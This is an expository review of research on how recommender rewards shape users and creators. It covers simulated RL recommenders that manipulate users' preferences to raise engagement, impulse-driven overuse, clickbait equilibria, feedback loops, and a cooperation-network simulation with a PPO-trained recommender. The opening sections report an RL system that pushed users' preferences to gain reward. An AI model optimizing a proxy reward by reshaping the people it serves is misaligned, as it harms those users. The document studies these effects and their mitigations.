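Reinforcement learning without a penalty drove most users into one region and achieved 31% more engagement than the short-sighted policy. Its recommendations had about zero value when judged by the users' original preferences. The short-sighted policy pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

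The penalty worked, but it eliminated 30% of the engagement that reinforcement learning had achieved. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but companies publish retention gains of 0.1% as successes, so few of them would accept it voluntarily. The loss depends on the simulation and the weights, and it might be much smaller on a real platform.

These figures depend on perfect knowledge of how users change. When Carroll and colleagues used their learned model for training and evaluation, it estimated the unpenalized policy's total over the three rows at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalized policy was close (15.15 against a true total of 15.52), so it still ranked the two correctly. But it overestimated the policy that changed users more, which is the error a safety check most needs to avoid.

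The study used only simulations, and Carroll and colleagues chose conditions in which a reinforcement learning system could increase its reward by manipulating users. They noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much such unwanted influence happens in practice.

### Which changes count as bad

Piano lessons could replace outrage in the two-item example. Suppose lessons bring the user back with probability 0.70 while the user is struggling with scales, and 0.90 once the user can play a tune. The expected number of visits is again 8, and a retention reward favors lessons over calm news for the same reason it favored outrage. A penalty on any departure from the user's initial preferences would count against lessons as well as outrage.

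Carroll and colleagues recognize this problem and call the comparison with initial preferences very crude, since people change all the time and a system that optimized this measure alone would try to keep them as they are. The comparison with random recommendations allows for some change, but it depends on what is on the platform. If most posts are outrage, random recommendations will also push users towards outrage, and the penalty won't count that shift. The penalty could also discourage good changes that random recommendations rarely produce, such as learning the piano.

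Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare the user with someone who could take in all the available content and had full control over how their preferences developed. Nobody can collect data on such a person. They therefore suggest using the penalty cautiously, to flag changes for further investigation, and accept that it will sometimes penalize harmless ones.

Asking users whether they approve of a change doesn't fully solve the problem, because their answer may depend on when they are asked. Someone who prefers calm news might be horrified at the prospect of coming to enjoy outrage, but glad of the change once it has happened. A platform that asks beforehand will block some changes that users would later have welcomed, while asking afterwards means relying on the opinions of people the platform has already changed. Choosing between the two is a value judgment that better prediction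 of preferences would not settle.

### Impulse and reflection

A recommender can also serve people badly without changing their preferences, because people often do things they don't want to do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

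Their model splits a user into an impulsive part and a reflective part, and takes the reflective part's preferences as the user's real ones. With probability p, an item appeals to impulse, and the user goes on to the next item without deciding anything. Otherwise the reflective part decides whether to stay. While it is still interested, it gains an average value v from each item, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Each item also costs W, the value of what the user could have done instead. For a user who visits, the expected results are

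items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the time when the user wants to be there. The second covers the time when the user has had enough but impulse keeps them scrolling. The reflective part anticipates all of this, and if the net benefit would be negative, the user doesn't open the app. Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, and let only p vary:

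| p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that raises p step by step would see sessions grow from 2 items to 6 and might conclude that users were getting happier. Then users would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the platform can vary only p, the value that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit.

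They also prove that when engagement and benefit are highest for different content, there are only two possible reasons. The more engaging content may appeal more to impulse, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while offering less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. Under a third theorem, which is favorable to platforms, maximizing engagement gives users nearly the greatest possible benefit if no content appeals much to impulse and all of it is about equally valuable. These theorems are about a model, so they apply to real users only as far as those users resemble it.

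In the model, retention has an advantage over session length because the reflective part of the user decides whether to visit. Suppose half of the users above have something better to do, so that W = 2 for them. If p rises from 0.4 to 0.75, their net benefit falls from 0.67 to below zero and they stop coming. Among the rest, the average session grows from 2.7 items to 5. A platform that looks only at session length will see it nearly double and miss the loss of half its visitors, which a visitor count would show. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend tracking both measures.

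This advantage depends on people opening the app by deliberate choice. If they also open it on impulse, as when someone reaches for their phone without thinking, a high return rate is no better as evidence than a long session. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the users in their model do not change over time, and that habit formation may be a major cause of overuse. The two-item example does let the user change, but it leaves out what the user wants on reflection.

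Rewarding long-term engagement can sometimes lead a platform to encourage less use. In the model in *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), extended consumption reduces a user's interest, and users leave for good if the recommendations too often fail to make up for this. A platform that maximizes long-term engagement may then do best by suggesting breaks. This result depends on overuse making people lose interest, and if overuse builds a habit instead, the same reward favors more overuse.

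### What it costs users to steer the algorithm

Users can try to protect themselves by ignoring content they don't want more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyzes the burden this places on them. In this model, a user's reflective part decides whether to engage with an item, and their impulsive part decides for how long. The recommender tries to maximize total engagement and infers each user's type from their choices.

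Suppose a user watches tempting videos for 20 minutes at a time and reads useful articles for 10 minutes. The user gets 8 units of value from each video and 10 from each article. If the user accepts every recommendation, a recommender rewarded for time spent does best by showing videos. Because videos last twice as long, the user has to accept fewer than half of them before articles earn the recommender more reward, and the user gives up 8 units of value with each refusal.

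Other users affect how hard this is. If enough of them really do prefer the videos, the recommender will show videos by default, and this user has to refuse them entirely to be recognized as different. One refusal costs 8 units and improves each later recommendation by 2. Shirali proves that refusing is worthwhile only if the user's effective horizon, roughly the number of interactions they take into account, is longer than

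(value of an article)/(value of an article − value of a video) = 10/(10 − 8) = 5

If a video were worth 9 units, a user would skip it only if their horizon exceeded 10. Users who don't look that far ahead will watch the videos, and the recommender will keep recommending them.

A button for signalling disinterest makes this easier, because users can tell the recommender what type they are without refusing every video. If pressing it takes 1 unit of effort, the critical horizon in this example falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. X has a similar "not interested" button and gives that signal a large negative weight.

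These results are also theorems, and they assume that users know what is good for them and that the recommender correctly infers their strategies. Shirali cites some evidence for the underlying behavior, from empirical studies in which people deliberately exaggerated how their tastes differed from other people's. But those studies do not establish how far ahead people usually look, which in this model determines whether they can steer a recommender.

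### Compulsive use as a two-player game

Planning ahead is especially hard for people whose use has become compulsive. Compulsive use is also the issue in lawsuits over addictive design. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates it as a game between a user and a recommender, each with its own rewards. The simulated user learns from experience and can form habits, unlike the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

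The user values each action in two ways. A habitual system remembers how rewarding the action was in the past, and a goal-directed system predicts its consequences. The simulation combines them as

value = β × goal-directed value + (1 − β) × habitual value

so a user with a low β acts mostly from habit. At each step, the user can pursue a healthy goal, wait or use social media. A short session has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, and long sessions can have harmful after-effects.

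The standard recommender in the simulation maximizes engagement. It earns 1 point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses 1 when they reject it. Livella and colleagues' alternative adds a second module, which earns 1 point when the user avoids content and loses 1 for prolonged use. The researchers ran each combination of settings 200 times for 100,000 steps and classified the user's behavior every 200 steps.

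With the standard recommender, users who found most content addictive usually ended up in the "addicted" category. This category describes users who chose short-term rewards too often and is not a medical diagnosis. Users who found most content non-addictive gradually left the platform for healthier activities. Very few users of either kind settled into moderate use.

Adding the second module reduced addiction, but many users eventually left, which a company would regard as a failure. The results improved when the engagement module learned more slowly, and improved further when feedback to either module updated both. Moderate use then became more stable across all types of user. The improvement held when the researchers increased the number of content options from 4 to 16. Some users still became addicted under difficult conditions.

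Livella and colleagues used only synthetic data, and their simulated users have no social ties. Their recommender mainly repeats what users have recently accepted and does not plan ahead. Compulsive use arose anyway because the users' habits carried over from one session to the next. Shortening a recommender's planning horizon would therefore remove its incentive to create such habits, but would not stop it from reinforcing them.

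## How the reward shapes what creators make and what gets seen

The examples so far assumed a fixed supply of posts, and the recommender only chose between calm news and outrage. On a real platform, many of the people who make posts earn money or influence from being seen. The ranking determines how many users see each post, so creators notice which kinds of posts reach many users and make more of them. The platform then trains its recommender on how users respond to the new supply. A reward can therefore change what people see even if nobody's preferences change.

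### Facebook's 2018 change

In 2018 Facebook began scoring posts by "meaningful social interactions". The score counted likes but gave more weight to comments, shares and other reactions, according to *Why Facebook is filled with hate, anger, and conflict*, a blog post on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being, partly by reducing the time they spent passively consuming professional content.

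That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a complaint to a senior Facebook official, according to the *Journal*'s article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Peretti wrote that the most divisive material was going viral, and that this gave publishers a reason to produce more of it. His example was the list "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". People shared it 13,000 times and left 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching an audience.

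Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism because such posts drew comments and reactions, according to a passage from Hagey and Horwitz's article quoted by Political Wire (2021). Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, cite the same reporting as evidence of a rise in negative political messages in Poland. Hagey and Horwitz also report that Zuckerberg resisted some of the fixes that staff proposed.

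A Facebook spokesperson replied that partisan divisions predated the company, and that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative. The company was also testing ways to show less political content, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*.

Old divisions can explain why angry posts do well, but not why publishers would start making more of them after a ranking change. However, publishers might have moved towards politics anyway, because 2018 was an election year in the United States. Data from NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, showed that about 14 months after the change, articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen and "angry" reactions dominated many pages. Nieman Lab concedes that this might have happened without the algorithm. Peretti was not a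 neutral witness, since BuzzFeed had built its business on going viral, according to the *Journal* text reproduced by Hot Air (2021). The finding by Facebook's researchers is the strongest evidence, since they had no obvious motive to blame their employer's ranking, but they had no version of Facebook with the old ranking to compare against.

### Clickbait and quality

Game theory offers a way to work out what a ranking rewards when there is no such comparison. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who divide their effort between quality and "gaming tricks". These are anything that raises engagement while making the user worse off, such as a misleading headline or an insulting tone, and "clickbait" will do as a name for all of them. In the simplest version, a post with quality q and clickbait b has

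engagement = q + b

cost to the creator = q + kb

benefit to the user = a + q − b/t

Here k, between 0 and 1, is the effort clickbait takes relative to quality, a is the user's benefit from a post that took no effort, and t is the user's tolerance for clickbait. A creator gains 1 if the platform shows their post to the user. The platform knows which posts the user would accept, meaning those with a benefit of at least zero, and shows the most engaging of them.

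In an equilibrium, no creator can gain by changing only their own behavior. Two creators who always made the same post would not be in equilibrium, because either could make their post slightly more engaging and win every user. In equilibrium, each creator therefore has to choose posts at random from a probability distribution.

With two creators, identical users, a = 1, t = 1 and free clickbait (k = 0), each creator adds as much clickbait as users will tolerate, so b = 1 + q and users get exactly zero benefit. The creators then compete on quality, which each draws uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A post with quality 0.6 beats the rival's post 60% of the time and costs 0.6, so it makes no profit on average. The same is true of every other quality in this range, and a post with quality above 1 costs more than it can earn, so neither creator can gain by deviating. Users see the more engaging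 of the two posts, which has an average quality of 2/3.

The same formulas give the outcome under other conditions:

| How the platform ranks posts | Average clickbait in the post shown | Average quality | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, with free clickbait | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, with clickbait at half the cost of quality | 1.06 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| By quality | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
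| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Random ranking gives creators no reason to make any effort. Immorlica and colleagues prove that users are still better off under it than under either version of engagement ranking when all users are identical and get some value from a post made without effort. With two types of user, engagement ranking can be better or worse for users than random ranking.

Immorlica and colleagues also prove that with identical users, average quality falls as clickbait takes more effort to make, because creators have less effort left for quality. They infer that a platform may improve quality by publishing its ranking formula, since creators then waste less effort learning to game it. That would support X's release of its weights. But in the table, making clickbait effortless raises quality from 0.14 to 0.67 and lowers the benefit to the user from 0.08 to zero, because the extra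 clickbait more than cancels the extra quality. Users in this example would therefore have a slight reason to prefer that the formula stay secret.

Retention would not reveal the problem, because users stay in all four rows. The platform never shows them a post that is worse than leaving. A reward of 1 for each user who stays would be the same whether users gained 1.67 or nothing. However, users who gain nothing are easy to attract elsewhere, and Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a platform that ranks by engagement may lose them to a competitor. Users also got no net benefit in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, but in that model the platform chose how strongly content appealed to impulse. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, competition between creators removes the benefit, and the platform only sorts what they make.

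Ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case with two creators, clickbait that takes no effort to make, and many types of user who differ widely in how much clickbait they tolerate. A creator can then realistically compete for only one type at a time. With ten equally common types, that is about a tenth of the users, too few to justify much effort on quality. Average quality is at most 0.1, compared with 0.67 when the platform ranks by quality and every creator competes for all users. With enough types, total engagement is lower too. This doesn't happen when users are identical. In practice, a platform can't observe quality directly and would have to estimate it, for instance from occasional surveys.

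One prediction of the model is that posts with more clickbait are also higher in quality. Users abandon a post that has too much clickbait for its quality, so a creator who adds more must also improve the content. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated how angry each post's author seemed. They used these ratings as a measure of clickbait and the number of likes as a measure of quality. Angrier posts did have more likes, but the correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the algorithmic feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political posts in the chronological feed, it was indistinguishable from zero. Likes are also a poor measure of quality because they are a form of engagement. If anger itself attracts likes, the same correlation would appear even if creators put no extra effort into content.

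Generative software, which can write a post or make a video in seconds, would change the cost of making content and the number of creators in this model. If clickbait is free and the cost of quality halves, the average quality of the post shown doubles to 1.33, but clickbait rises by the same amount and the benefit to the user stays at zero. If the cost of quality instead stays the same and the number of creators rises from 2 to 100, the average post's quality falls from 0.5 to 0.01, but the quality of the post that users see falls only from 0.67 to 0.50, because the platform shows only the most engaging one. These figures are extrapolations from the formulas, not evidence about any platform. They also assume that the platform scores all 100 posts without error, which is hard when many posts are new and nobody has clicked on them yet.

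### Niche or mass appeal

The reward also affects whether creators serve different audiences or all make much the same thing. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, describe each item by a list of amounts, such as its drama and its comedy, and each user by how much they value each ingredient. An item's value to a user is the sum of the amounts multiplied by these tastes. The platform shows each user the item with the highest value. A producer earns 1 for each user who is shown their item, and pays

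cost = (length of the item's list of amounts)ᵐ

where length means the square root of the sum of squares. The proportions of the ingredients are the item's genre, and the length is its quality. The exponent m determines how steeply the cost rises with quality.

In a simple example, one user values only drama and another values only comedy. If a film's qualities are treated as a vector, its cost is the vector's length raised to the power m. A film with one unit of drama has length 1 and costs 1. Adding a unit of comedy to please both users increases the length to √2 and the cost to 2 to the power m/2. If m = 2, the combined film costs 2, the same as two separate films. If m = 3, it costs 2.83, so producers do better to specialize.

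Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this is the dividing line. More generally, when users fall into two equal groups whose tastes are separated by an angle θ, an equilibrium in which all producers make the same genre exists only if

m ≤ 2/(1 − cos θ)

For the drama and comedy fans, θ is 90° and the limit is 2. At 60° the limit is 4, and it grows without bound as the two groups' tastes converge, because one film can then please everyone at low cost. The number of producers does not affect the limit. When all producers make one genre, competition drives their profit to zero, while specialized producers can keep some profit because they compete less directly. With a finite number of producers and two groups of users, any equilibrium with more than one genre contains infinitely many genres, each a different blend, so producers do not simply split into a drama camp and a comedy camp.

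In this model the platform always shows the best match. Real platforms add some randomness, partly to find out what people like, and Hron and colleagues examine what that does to creators. All items in their model have the same quality, so creators choose only a genre. The chance that a user sees item i is

exp(scoreᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of exp(score/τ) over all items

where τ, the "temperature", sets the amount of randomness. If two items have scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the user sees the better match 98% of the time when τ = 0.1, but only 60% of the time when τ = 1.

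Hron and colleagues find that randomness in recommendations hurts niche creators, even though it puts their work in front of more people. At a high temperature, where recommendations are more random, even a perfect match wins only slightly more than an equal share of a user's attention. Creators then do best by raising their average score across all users, so they all converge on the average user's taste. At a low temperature, creators seek out niches and defend them, or keep shifting position without settling. Hron and colleagues also placed 10 or 100 simulated creators among tastes estimated from real film ratings and listening records. At a temperature of τ = 1, the creators bunched together in both datasets.

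Both models assume that creators know how the recommender will rank anything they might make. Real creators learn this by trial and error, using the statistics that platforms give them. They may copy whatever worked recently instead of finding the best response, so the models are more useful for identifying the direction of the incentives than for predicting the outcome on a particular platform.

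These effects are hard to detect with A/B tests because viewers in both groups draw on the same supply of posts. If a new ranking favors outrage, the test measures how people respond to the outrage that already exists, not to what creators will make once the ranking applies to everyone. A platform can't easily randomize creators instead, because each version of the ranking would then have to limit a creator's work to part of the audience. Hron and colleagues add that creators often take longer to adapt than a test lasts. They propose that platforms simulate creators' responses before releasing a change. When they tried this with film ratings, a more detailed model of users' tastes gave creators stronger incentives to make content for men, who were 71% of the users.

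### Training on the system's own output

Even if creators never adapted, the recommender's rankings would affect its later training. Users mostly click on what they see first, which the recommender determines. If the next round of training doesn't correct for this, it will count some clicks caused by the ranking as evidence of users' tastes.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, ten new items appeared and each user picked an item they had not picked before. Users chose based on their rough idea of how much they would like each item, multiplied by a factor that shrank further down the list. An item in fifth place had to look 3.6 times as attractive as the top item to be chosen.

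Chaney and colleagues compared several common recommendation methods, including ranking by popularity, by the choices of a user's friends, and by patterns in everyone's past choices (matrix factorization). They trained each method in two ways. In one, they trained it once on 50 rounds without recommendations and then ran it for another 50. In the other, they started it after 10 rounds and retrained it on all the accumulated data in each of the remaining 90.

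To measure how alike users had become, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the system rated most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. If one user picked A, B and C and the other picked B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. Similar users should share some choices anyway, so the researchers subtracted the overlap the same users would have had under a perfect recommender, one with exact information about how much each user would enjoy each item.

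When the recommender trained only once, users' choices became slightly more similar than ideal, then drifted back to the ideal level. With repeated training, every method except random recommendation pushed similarity above the ideal, and it kept growing without making users better off. The users who lost the most benefit compared with perfect recommendations were generally those whose choices had become most like their neighbors'. This suggests that the loop is worst for people with unusual tastes, whom the system fits poorly and steers towards what similar users choose.

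A platform could stop its recommender from making users more alike and still concentrate consumption on popular items. Matrix factorization and a method based on labelled attributes of the items made users about equally alike, but matrix factorization left consumption more unequal, with a few items taking a larger share. Chaney and colleagues also tried weighting the training data to correct for the recommender's influence. In a preliminary test, this made users better off and less alike, so at least part of the damage comes from retraining on uncorrected data and is avoidable.

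*Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) found that popular items don't always become steadily more dominant. In a large production recommender with millions of items, nearly all of the shift towards popular items happened at the first recommendation. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, simulated users who had no tastes and chose at random from each list of recommendations, so any trend had to come from the system. Each user began with one random item, on average at the 50th percentile of popularity, and the next item was about 34 percentile points higher. Popularity then drifted down very slightly on average, to the 83rd percentile after 50 steps, although it rose for about 41% of users.

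Yao and colleagues also simulated users who avoided popular items. The production system adapted only partly, and these users ended up with moderately popular items. In the small system, users who rated popular films badly got less popular ones. Systems may therefore favor popular items by default when they have little data about a user, and clear feedback may at least partly override that default.

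This doesn't contradict the results on retraining, because Yao and colleagues kept each model fixed while a simulated user interacted with it, arguing that platforms retrain much less often than people click. Chaney and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a recommender only once, with an early jump and no runaway growth afterwards. The growth appeared only when the recommender repeatedly learned from choices it had influenced, as recommenders on live platforms normally do over months.

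## A simulated society in which recommenders choose social ties

Most of the simulated users described so far never interact with each other. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Francisco Carvalho's master's thesis (Carvalho, 2021), simulates a small society in which users do interact and the recommender influences whom they interact with. A preprint with the same title (Carvalho, 2022) describes the simulation more briefly. Carvalho argues for simulation because testing new rewards on a live platform is expensive, puts large numbers of people at risk and is arguably unethical.

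### What the model has to contain

Carvalho begins with eight requirements for any model of this problem, which he draws from the literature on the social effects of recommenders. The model needs an environment, users and a recommender. The recommender should know much more than the users, who should know only their own surroundings.

The model also needs two kinds of interaction. The recommender makes recommendations to users, and users' actions change the environment. Carvalho proposes judging recommenders by measuring this change. Finally, the model needs three utilities, or measures of success: one for the recommender, one for each user and one for society. Separate measures let a researcher detect side-effects, because society's utility can fall while the recommender's rises.

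Carvalho then matches each part of a platform to a part of his simulation, with Twitter as the example:

| On a platform | In the simulation | On Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender | Rule for choosing new neighbors | Twitter's recommender |
| User | Node in a graph | User |
| Environment | The nodes in the network | The world |
| User's action on the environment | Two-player game with a neighbor | Action online or offline |
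| Recommended item | Proposed neighbor | Tweet or account |
| User's utility | Payoff from the games | Long-term life satisfaction (?) |
| Society's utility | Share of cooperators | ? |
| Engagement | Number of rewiring requests | Time spent on the site |

The question marks are Carvalho's. He found no data on long-term satisfaction or social benefit that would let him check his framework against a real platform, but he can calculate both exactly in the simulation.

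An edge between two users means that they interact repeatedly or see each other's posts. Every user both produces and consumes, so Carvalho considers the model best suited to social networks. A model of a shop would need separate buyers and sellers.

Carvalho presents the experiment as a test of rewarding user retention, but the number of rewiring requests measures engagement. His simulated users can't leave, so there are no return visits to reward.

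### The cooperation game

The society comes from an earlier model of how cooperation survives in networks, by Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*. Carvalho chose it because researchers had already studied it, it is cheap to run, and its graph resembles a social network. Each user is either a cooperator or a defector and plays the same way with every neighbor. In each game, the user earns:

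| | Neighbor cooperates | Neighbor defects |
|---|---|---|
| User cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| User defects | 2 | 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The reward for mutual cooperation is R = 1, the punishment for mutual defection is P = 0, the temptation to cheat is T = 2, and the payoff of a cooperator whose partner cheats is S = −1. In effect, each cooperator gives up 1 so that the neighbor gets 2. A user gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the neighbor does, but two cooperators are both better off than two defectors. Santos and colleagues examined a range of values for T and S, and this combination was the least favorable to cooperation.

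A user's payoff is the total from one game with each neighbor. A cooperator's payoff is the number of cooperating neighbors minus the number of defecting ones, and a defector's is twice the number of cooperating neighbors.

### How users copy each other

At each step, the program picks a random user A and one of A's neighbors, B. It calculates both payoffs, then updates either A's strategy or the tie between the two. In a strategy update, A copies B's strategy with probability

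p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(payoff of B − payoff of A)))

This is called the Fermi rule, after a formula in statistical physics. The parameter β determines how much payoffs affect the choice. At β = 0, A copies B half the time regardless of payoffs. As β grows, A becomes almost certain to copy B if B earns more, and almost certain not to if B earns less.

Suppose A is a cooperator with three cooperating neighbors and one defecting neighbor, B. A earns 3 − 1 = 2. If B has two cooperating neighbors and two defecting ones, B earns 4. At β = 0.1, A copies B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)) ≈ 0.55. At β = 0.005, the probability is 0.5025. Carvalho uses β = 0.1 in his smallest society and β = 0.005 in his two largest.

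Carvalho's preprint is unclear about the signs of the payoff differences, so anyone rebuilding the model should take them from Santos and colleagues. The preprint's formula subtracts A's payoff from B's, but its pseudocode does the reverse. Both also use the same probability for copying and for changing ties, although these need opposite signs. With the wrong sign, users would tend to copy neighbors who earn less, so cooperation would spread without any help.

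A formula in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) offers a check on the direction in which Carvalho's users copied. The formula gives the probability that cooperators take over a population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Consider ten users, five of them cooperators, with four random neighbors each. Defectors earn 4.9 more than cooperators on average, and at β = 0.1 the cooperators take over with probability

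1/(1 + exp(0.1 × 4.9 × 5)) ≈ 0.08

With the sign reversed, the probability would be 0.92. In Carvalho's runs with ten users and no rewiring, the average final share of cooperators was also 0.08, so his code probably had the right sign for copying. This check doesn't cover the sign for changing ties.

### What weak selection means

In evolutionary game theory, a small β is called weak selection, because success has little influence on which strategies spread. At β = 0.005, any single decision is almost a coin toss. If 10,000 cooperators like A each considered copying a defector like B, about 5,025 would do so, compared with about 4,975 of 10,000 such defectors considering the cooperator.

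However, Carvalho's small and large societies differ less than their two values of β suggest. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) notes that multiplying all payoffs by some factor has the same effect as multiplying β by it. Each user's payoff here is a total over all neighbors, so payoffs tend to differ more between users when people have more ties. If a cooperator and a defector have the same number of ties and the same number of cooperating neighbors, the defector earns 1 more per tie. The cooperator then copies the defector with probability 0.60 when they each have 4 ties and β = 0.1, and with probability 0.54 when they each have 30 ties and β = 0.005.

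These small advantages also accumulate. In a society of 500 that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, Traulsen and colleagues' formula gives cooperators less than one chance in a quadrillion of ever taking over through copying alone. Weak selection slows the spread of defection, but stopping it requires another mechanism.

Other models assume that people respond to success much more strongly. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* uses β = 1, which it describes as consistent with experiments on human behavior. In the example above, A would copy B with probability 0.88. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* uses β = 10, which would make copying almost certain. It is also unclear how much people copy success. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) point out that there has been surprisingly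 little evidence on whether people imitate more successful opponents in such games.

The choice of β could therefore affect the results. For example, a recommender that promotes cooperation at β = 0.005 might fail to do so at β = 1. Santos and colleagues found that weaker selection helps cooperators win, because users who earn less are more likely to keep their strategy and pass it on. More generally, *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that in some games, the ranking of strategies changes as selection becomes stronger.

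### How users change their ties

Users are satisfied with a tie to a cooperator and want to replace a tie to a defector. This is true of defectors as well, because they earn 2 from a cooperator and nothing from another defector. Suppose that Ana cooperates and her neighbor Ben defects. Ana succeeds in replacing Ben with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(Ana's payoff − Ben's payoff)))

and otherwise the tie stays as it is. If Ana earns 2 and Ben earns 4, this probability is 0.45 at β = 0.1. The person who earns more is more likely to get their way, which gives Ben a slight advantage here. If both defect, one of them always replaces the other: Ana replaces Ben with probability p, and Ben replaces Ana with probability 1 − p.

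In Carvalho's pseudocode, the program picks a user and then one of that user's neighbors, and the tie between them can change only if the neighbor is a defector. If Ana cooperates and Ben defects, their tie can change only when the program picks Ana first. Santos and colleagues describe the rule in terms of the tie, without this restriction.

In the 2006 model, Ana's new neighbor is a random neighbor of Ben's. Carvalho uses this local rule as a baseline without a recommender. Santos and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that people with limited information are more likely to meet friends of friends than strangers, and that Ben's neighbors are promising candidates because he has also been looking for cooperators.

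Carvalho's main change lets any rule choose the new neighbor, including a trained recommender that can see the whole network. If the recommender chooses Carla, a cooperator, Ana's payoff from the tie rises from −1 to 1. Ben loses the 2 he was earning from Ana, and Carla gains 1. If Ana were a defector, she would also gain 2, but Ben would lose nothing and Carla would lose 1. Each recommendation therefore affects the payoffs of people who didn't ask for it, and these payoffs influence who copies whom later.

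Santos and colleagues prevent users from losing their only tie, to keep the network connected. Carvalho rules out recommending users to themselves or to their existing neighbors.

Everyone starts with the same number of ties, but rewiring can make some users much better connected than others. Carvalho measures this by the variance in the number of ties, which he calls heterogeneity. The variance is 0 if everyone has 4 ties, and 4 if half the users have 2 ties and half have 6. He tracks it because earlier work found that very unequal networks can help cooperation survive.

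### The speed of rewiring

W is the ratio of how often users change ties to how often they reconsider their strategies. Each step is a strategy update with probability 1/(1 + W) and a rewiring update otherwise, so the two are equally frequent at W = 1, while 80% of updates are rewiring updates at W = 4. A high W represents a society where people are quick to drop neighbors who exploit them.

Under the local rule, cooperation can win simply because ties change quickly. Santos and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with 30 ties each and β = 0.005, starting with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. Once W exceeded about 4, cooperators eliminated the defectors. The threshold was lower when selection was weaker and when users had fewer ties, since they had fewer to replace.

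Carvalho trains all his recommenders at W = 1. In a society like the one Santos and colleagues simulated, this value would be well below the threshold, so cooperation would not reliably win if users followed the local rule. This leaves room for a recommender to improve the outcome.

### How the recommender ranks users

Each training step is one request for a new neighbor, and users may copy each other any number of times between requests. An episode ends when everyone has the same strategy or the simulation reaches its time limit.

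The recommender receives each user's strategy and number of ties, a table of who is tied to whom, and the identity of the user who needs a neighbor. Payoffs aren't among the inputs. It gives user i the score

scoreᵢ = S(h_g, h_f, hᵢ)

where hᵢ is a numerical summary of user i, h_f is the summary of the person who needs a neighbor, and h_g combines the summaries of everyone in the network. S is a small neural network with a single layer. During training, the recommender picks users at random with probabilities based on their scores, so that it tries different options. In tests, it always picks the user with the highest score.

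Carvalho compares two neural networks for producing the summaries. One is a multilayer perceptron, a standard design that repeatedly takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function. It processes each user separately and ignores the table of ties. Two cooperators with ten ties each would therefore get the same score, even if one had only cooperating neighbors and the other only defecting ones.

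The other is a graph attention network, which can tell these two cooperators apart. It combines each user's features with those of the user's neighbors and learns how much weight to give each neighbor, which makes it slower to train. In preliminary tests, Carvalho also tried a simpler graph network without these learned weights, but it couldn't learn even a simple function of a user's own features. He suspects it mixed each user's features too thoroughly with the neighbors'.

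### How training changes the policy

Carvalho trains the recommender with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy can gain from a large change in a single update. As at Kuaishou, a critic learns to estimate future rewards. The difference between how well a recommendation turned out and how well the policy was expected to do from that point is called the advantage. PPO makes recommendations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For each recommendation, it tries to maximize

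the smaller of (ratio × advantage) and (limit × advantage)

The ratio is the new probability of making the recommendation divided by the old one. The limit is 1 + ε if the advantage is positive and 1 − ε if it is negative, where ε is a small number.

For illustration, suppose ε = 0.2 and the policy recommended Carla with probability 0.10. If the recommendation turned out well, raising that probability improves the training objective only up to 0.12 in the same update. If it turned out badly, lowering the probability helps only down to 0.08. In a noisy simulation, these limits prevent one lucky or unlucky batch of episodes from changing the policy too much.

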